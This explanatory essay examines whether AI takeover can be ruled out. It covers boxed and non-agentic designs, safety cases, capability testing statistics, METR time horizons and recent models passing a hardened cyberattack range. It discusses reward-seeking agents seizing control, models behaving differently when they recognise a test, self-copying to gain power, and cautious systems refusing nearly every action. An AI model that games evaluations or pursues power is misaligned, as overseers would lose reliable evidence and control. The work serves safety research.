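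BoMAI learns to choose actions that bring reward. An ordinary agent of this kind might gain by seizing control of whatever provides its rewards. BoMAI works in short episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and communicates by printing text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after all the rewards it tries to maximise are fixed, so gaining power there would not increase them.

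Inside the room, BoMAI keeps a list of world-models, each a hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each model a prior probability and updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem. At the start of an episode it picks the most probable model and plans the best actions according to that model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with probability

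min(1, *η* × expected information gain),

where *η* is a fixed number. BoMAI therefore relies on the mentor most when it expects to learn most.

The first assumption is that BoMAI's list of hypotheses includes the true description of the environment, and that a similar list includes the mentor's way of acting. BoMAI's list must therefore be enormous, and might contain every hypothesis a computer could simulate. The prior must also have finite entropy, which means BoMAI starts with a finite amount to learn. If it began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it would have 10 bits to learn, so it could expect to gain a tenth of a bit on at most about 100 occasions.

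From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of the episodes falls towards zero. They also prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for its own actions and the mentor's, and that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They call this human-level intelligence because the result doesn't depend on the task, and they suspect that BoMAI would do far better than people.

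Outside power must be useless to BoMAI, and BoMAI must also believe that it is. Two models can fit the same past perfectly but differ in what determines rewards. In one, the reward is whatever the operator gives, while in the other it also depends on events outside the room that BoMAI's actions might influence. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that result from BoMAI's actions in that episode.

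To favour benign models, they make a model's prior probability proportional to *βˡ*, where *l* is the memory the model uses during an episode and *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 1/2, a model that needs ten more units of memory starts out 1,024 times less probable, other things being equal. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone.

That last idea is the second assumption. Stated precisely, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. The proof then has three steps:

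1. With probability 1, BoMAI's favoured model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires.
2. If *β* is small enough, the favoured model is very likely, from some episode on, to use no more memory than the true one.
3. An accurate model that wasn't benign would use more, so from then on the favoured model is benign.

In symbols, the result is

lim (*β* → 0) P(from some episode on, every favoured model is benign) = 1.

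So for any level of confidence short of certainty, such as 99 per cent, some *β* achieves it. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that *β*, or the episode after which BoMAI is safe. It holds only in the limit because BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and may plan with a wrong and dangerous model before it has seen enough. A disaster in the tenth episode wouldn't contradict the theorem, just as a sequence of a million 1s followed by endless 0s still converges to 0.

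Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they concede it is "hand-waving" and not part of the proof.

The second assumption is also uncertain. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refines the prior and looks for evidence. The 2019 paper had already found that memory use rose with environment size among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard. This supports the general idea that larger worlds need larger models, but doesn't show that every dangerous model needs more memory than the true one.

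The theorem covers one algorithm in one physical arrangement, and it assumes that no information leaks from the room and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It doesn't cover deployed AI models. BoMAI compares every computable hypothesis about the world, which no real computer could do, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". Many deployed models also have internet access and work on tasks with consequences long after a session ends.

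Even a practical version of BoMAI could only advise the operator, not run a factory or a research programme itself. Its reward would also depend on convincing the operator, so its answers would be correct only as far as the operator could tell good answers from bad ones. But it could still be intelligent, because the proof doesn't limit how well it predicts or plans.

### Scientist AI

BoMAI still pursues a goal. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals. One component generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities based on several theories, instead of relying on only the most likely one. The researchers call it non-agentic because it is meant to understand the world, not to act in it.

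This is a design rather than a theorem. The closest formal guarantee is in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and others; preprint 2024, conference 2025), which is about how to limit the chance that an action does harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

A step in the BoMAI proof shows how such a limit can work. The probability that a Bayesian reasoner gives to the true theory rises and falls as evidence comes in, but the average of 1 divided by that probability stays the same. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the inverse starts at 1,000 and its average stays there, so the chance that it ever reaches 100,000 is at most 1,000/100,000, or 1 per cent. In general, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*.

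A cautious system can therefore consider every theory whose probability is at least 1 in 100,000 and use the highest chance of harm that any of them gives. With 99 per cent confidence, the true chance of harm never exceeds that estimate. Unlike the BoMAI theorem, this result holds from the first observation.

The drawback is excessive caution. Suppose one theory has a probability of 99.9 per cent and implies a one-in-a-million chance of harm from some action, while another has a probability of 0.1 per cent and implies a 50 per cent chance. The average chance of harm is about 0.05 per cent, but the cautious estimate is 50 per cent. A system that refused every action with a high estimate might refuse nearly everything until it had enough evidence to dismiss the alarming theories.

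The guarantee covers systems that calculate these probabilities exactly, have the true theory on their list and use a definition of harm that captures what people care about. Whoever chooses the threshold must also know the true theory's initial probability, or a minimum for it, without knowing which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues intend to train neural networks to approximate the probabilities, and the theorem doesn't limit the resulting error. Deployed language models don't meet these conditions either, and nobody has shown that their estimates come close to the exact ones.

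A Scientist AI could still be very useful for explaining data and estimating what an experiment would show. But it would not carry out tasks, which is what companies want from AI agents. If somebody put it inside a loop that chose actions based on its answers, the whole system would be an agent, and a proof that the Scientist AI has no goals would not cover the whole system.

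## What tests can show about a particular model

No theorem covers the AI models that companies release today, so any claim that one of them can't cause a disaster has to rest on tests. Engineers in other dangerous industries have the same problem, and they respond by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They are supposed to keep it up to date until they retire the system. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

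Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain how AI developers could do the same. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The owner could argue that the robber is honest, or that he is in jail, but the simplest reassurance would be that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. The equivalent for AI is an inability argument, in which developers try to show that a particular model lacks a capability it would need to cause a stated harm. If the argument succeeds, the model couldn't cause that harm whatever its goals were and however carelessly people guarded it.

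### The steps of an inability argument

Somebody making an inability argument has to:

1. name the harm;
2. identify a capability that the model would need to cause it;
3. test the model for that capability, or for an easier substitute;
4. show that elicitation was adequate, meaning that the testers brought out the best performance of which the model is capable;
5. leave a margin for improvements after the test.

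Testers use substitute tasks because it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can, for example, build a weapon. A substitute should be a task that anyone with the dangerous capability could do. Everyone who can run a marathon can run a mile, so a person who can't run a mile can't run a marathon. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the harm is that AI systems acquire destructive power, perhaps by copying themselves across the internet and earning money. The substitute is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A model that can't open an account can't earn money there, but it might still earn money some other way, which would make the substitute a poor one.

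*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), works through a cyber example. The harm is an attack on critical national infrastructure, such as the power supply. The capability is helping a technically minded person with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. As a substitute test for this capability, the paper proposes capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters.

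Testers would first measure how well untrained people and apprentices do on these puzzles using only internet search. If untrained people who use the model still score below the apprentices, the developer can claim that the model doesn't raise them to the apprentices' level.

The claim depends on how well the puzzles represent real attacks. Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose puzzles the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues call such objections "defeaters" and want developers to state them in the safety case.

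They also suggest concentrating on the easiest ways of causing harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This rule is safer for people, whose skills tend to build on one another, than for AI. A model can be poor at tasks people find easy and still excel at ones they find hard.

No test covers kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring the model after its release and having a plan to withdraw it quickly. That part of the safety case depends on people reacting in time, rather than on the model's inability. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can effectively recall a model once the public has copies of it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler inability argument, but warns that such an argument might not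 be sound or sufficient even for near-term systems.

### Getting the best out of the model

One demonstration is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is harder, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given it the wrong tools. They can reword the instructions, add a web browser, or write software that lets the model plan and check its work over many steps. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of people doing the task.

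Clymer and colleagues regard failure after this kind of fine-tuning as strong evidence of inability, but they list several ways it can mislead. The examples may be too few, or they may show a method that doesn't suit the model when another would. Goemans and colleagues add that a government planning a cyberattack might have a better private collection of examples than the testers do.

GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much elicitation can matter. A tester who used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

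Outside testers also need to know how the developer prepared the model. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a poor score is weaker evidence of inability if testers can't rule this out.

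### What 300 failures prove

Suppose that elicitation was perfect, and that a model attempted a dangerous task 300 times and failed every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

When *p* is 1 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent. A higher *p* would make the run of failures even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the upper bound on *p* at 95 per cent confidence. For *n* failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/*n* once *n* is fairly large.

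| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 22% | about 220,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3 million | about one in a million | about 1 |

A model that fails in all 300 trials of a test could still succeed 10,000 times in a million uses of the same kind. Its true success rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failures without a success.

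Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 tries at each of ten puzzles, and success depends entirely on the puzzle, the testers have only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of such puzzles that the model can solve is then about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The attempts may also be unrepresentative. Clymer and colleagues note that a model typically receives far more inputs after its release than during testing, so a rare input that causes a disaster may never come up in the tests. Some users will deliberately search for such inputs, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. A success rate measured on inputs the testers chose is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave after release.

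Besides counting failures, testers can learn what a model can't do by giving it easier tasks. We can be confident without 3 million trials that GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that often drifted off topic, can't take over a power grid, because it fails at vastly easier tasks. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model on easier versions of a dangerous task to find out how far it is from managing the full task. They call this distance a margin of safety, and an inability argument for a modern model depends heavily on how well testers can measure it.

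### METR's time horizons

The best-known scale for this purpose is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours if it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

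Evaluators can turn a time horizon into a rough margin of safety. Suppose an attack requires a task that would take an expert 160 hours, and the best model has a horizon of 10 hours. The horizon would have to double four times to reach 160. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, defenders would have about 17 months.

That figure is much less certain than it looks. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whichever assumptions were used. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the model's real horizon is 23 hours instead of 10, the 17 months fall to about a year.

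The estimated time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, though the model hadn't changed. A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

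An attacker may also accept a success rate far below 50 per cent. METR fits a curve in which success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If a model's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, the curve predicts a 1 per cent success rate on tasks about 200 times as long as the 50 per cent horizon. That figure is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the data, but it shows that the 50 per cent horizon isn't a limit on what a model can do with enough attempts.

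By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, testers know that its horizon is at least that long but not how much longer. That result can help someone raise an alarm, but it can't support an inability argument, which needs an upper limit.

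METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. The models did worst where success depended on judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

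Other findings from late 2026 support this. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work. In his analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

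This is probably the best current evidence for sceptics, since a long campaign to take power would require a lot of judgement. The models could still do harm, though. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard, is also one of two that passed the hardest hacking test the British government had built.

### How findings of inability have held up

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any setting where they might plausibly end up. Goemans and colleagues described autonomous AI attackers as speculative. Both judgements were reasonable for the models of the time, and nothing since has shown that those models were more dangerous than they seemed. But such judgements are little guide to later models, and in cybersecurity they were out of date within two years.

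Developers now publish thresholds, capability levels that oblige them to take stronger precautions. OpenAI's highest level is "Critical". Under its 2025 rules, a model could reach this level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

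In August, OpenAI said it could no longer make an inability argument for Astra, meaning that it could not rule out the capability. It might have had to say this even if Astra lacked the capability. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI treated the capability as present. A company that waited for proof of danger before acting would have lost those weeks, so it makes sense to strengthen precautions as soon as the inability argument fails.

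AISI's December results supported OpenAI's decision. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

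GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so its success rate there is above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it had failed all 12, its success rate could still have been as high as 22 per cent. Testers would struggle to lower that limit much by repeating the test, because a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Showing that the success rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs, all of them failures, and would cost about $500 million.

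Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reservations about this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

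These reservations weaken the case that the models could do the same to a real company. But to argue that the models lack this ability, the developer would now have to show that human defenders or a messier network would have stopped them. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it saw, and better software or a larger budget might improve their results.

Other negative findings still stand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, judges several capabilities absent:

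- helping to make *novel* chemical or biological weapons, a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2;
- substituting for Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers;
- doubling the pace of AI development in a sustained way;
- developing new offensive techniques in cybersecurity, of which Anthropic saw no indication.

Anthropic does treat the model as able to help with *known* chemical and biological weapons. Its reason for the finding on novel ones is that Opus 5.5 didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the threshold.

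Anthropic reached the same conclusion in November about a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In an exercise that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably isn't over the threshold, but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have crossed it. This is a serious gap, because a developer who hasn't set the threshold in advance can always conclude that its latest model falls below it.

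The finding about the pace of AI development is less secure. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October. Its main estimate, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken literally, this means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, with a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so METR's estimate neither confirms nor rules out a doubling.

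In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In Anthropic's defence, her estimate includes unreleased models more capable than Mythos 5.2. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to protect confidential information, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

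OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High, the next level down, for biological and chemical weapons. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at High for AI self-improvement. The remaining inability claims are therefore that the model has not reached Critical for biological and chemical weapons or for self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that it has reached Critical in biology, but he isn't confident of this.

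### Better tools and more copies

A model can become more dangerous after testing without anyone changing it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of prompting models to reason step by step, which greatly improved what existing models could do. Somebody can also train a model for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November, describes a model trained to find exploitable software weaknesses so that people can fix them. A finding that a general model lacks some hacking skill wouldn't cover a version trained to hack.

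A developer can allow for this by leaving a wide margin or by retesting whenever better tools appear. Retesting helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model. A model that anyone can download can't be withdrawn, so the margin has to cover every tool and kind of extra training that people will devise for as long as they use it.

Tests of a single agent may also reveal little about what a thousand agents could do. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a network, 300 agents trying independently have about a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would probably be lower. But agents can also divide the work and share what they learn, as about 1,200 did during the Hugging Face attack. Clymer and colleagues consider it generally impractical to apply an inability argument to a large group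 of AI systems, and recommend a separate study of how the systems might cause harm together.

### One model, one setting, one period

At most, a good inability argument supports something like "This version of the model, working alone with these tools and no more than $1,000 of computing per attempt, very probably cannot break into a network of this kind before the end of March." Such a claim can be useful. A regulator could allow a release because of it, and a sceptic could fairly cite it against somebody who says that this model is about to seize power by hacking.

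"Very probably" has to stay, because no finite number of failures brings the upper bound down to zero. Goemans and colleagues don't attach a number to the acceptable risk in their template, because they think nobody can yet calculate one reliably. The date has to stay too. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a limited period, after which the developer must apply again, just as operators of other dangerous technologies must renew their certificates.

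A missing capability rules out takeover as a whole only if every route to power requires it. A model that can't break into networks might still gain influence by persuading people or by doing work they come to depend on. Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities are indispensable, so a developer would have to make a separate argument for each known route and admit that there may be others.

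Inability arguments also work best for the models people find least useful. Clymer and colleagues rate them "weak" for very capable AI, because a system able to do half of all intellectual work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities. A developer who wants to release such a system has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that it can be trusted not to misuse its capabilities even without safeguards.
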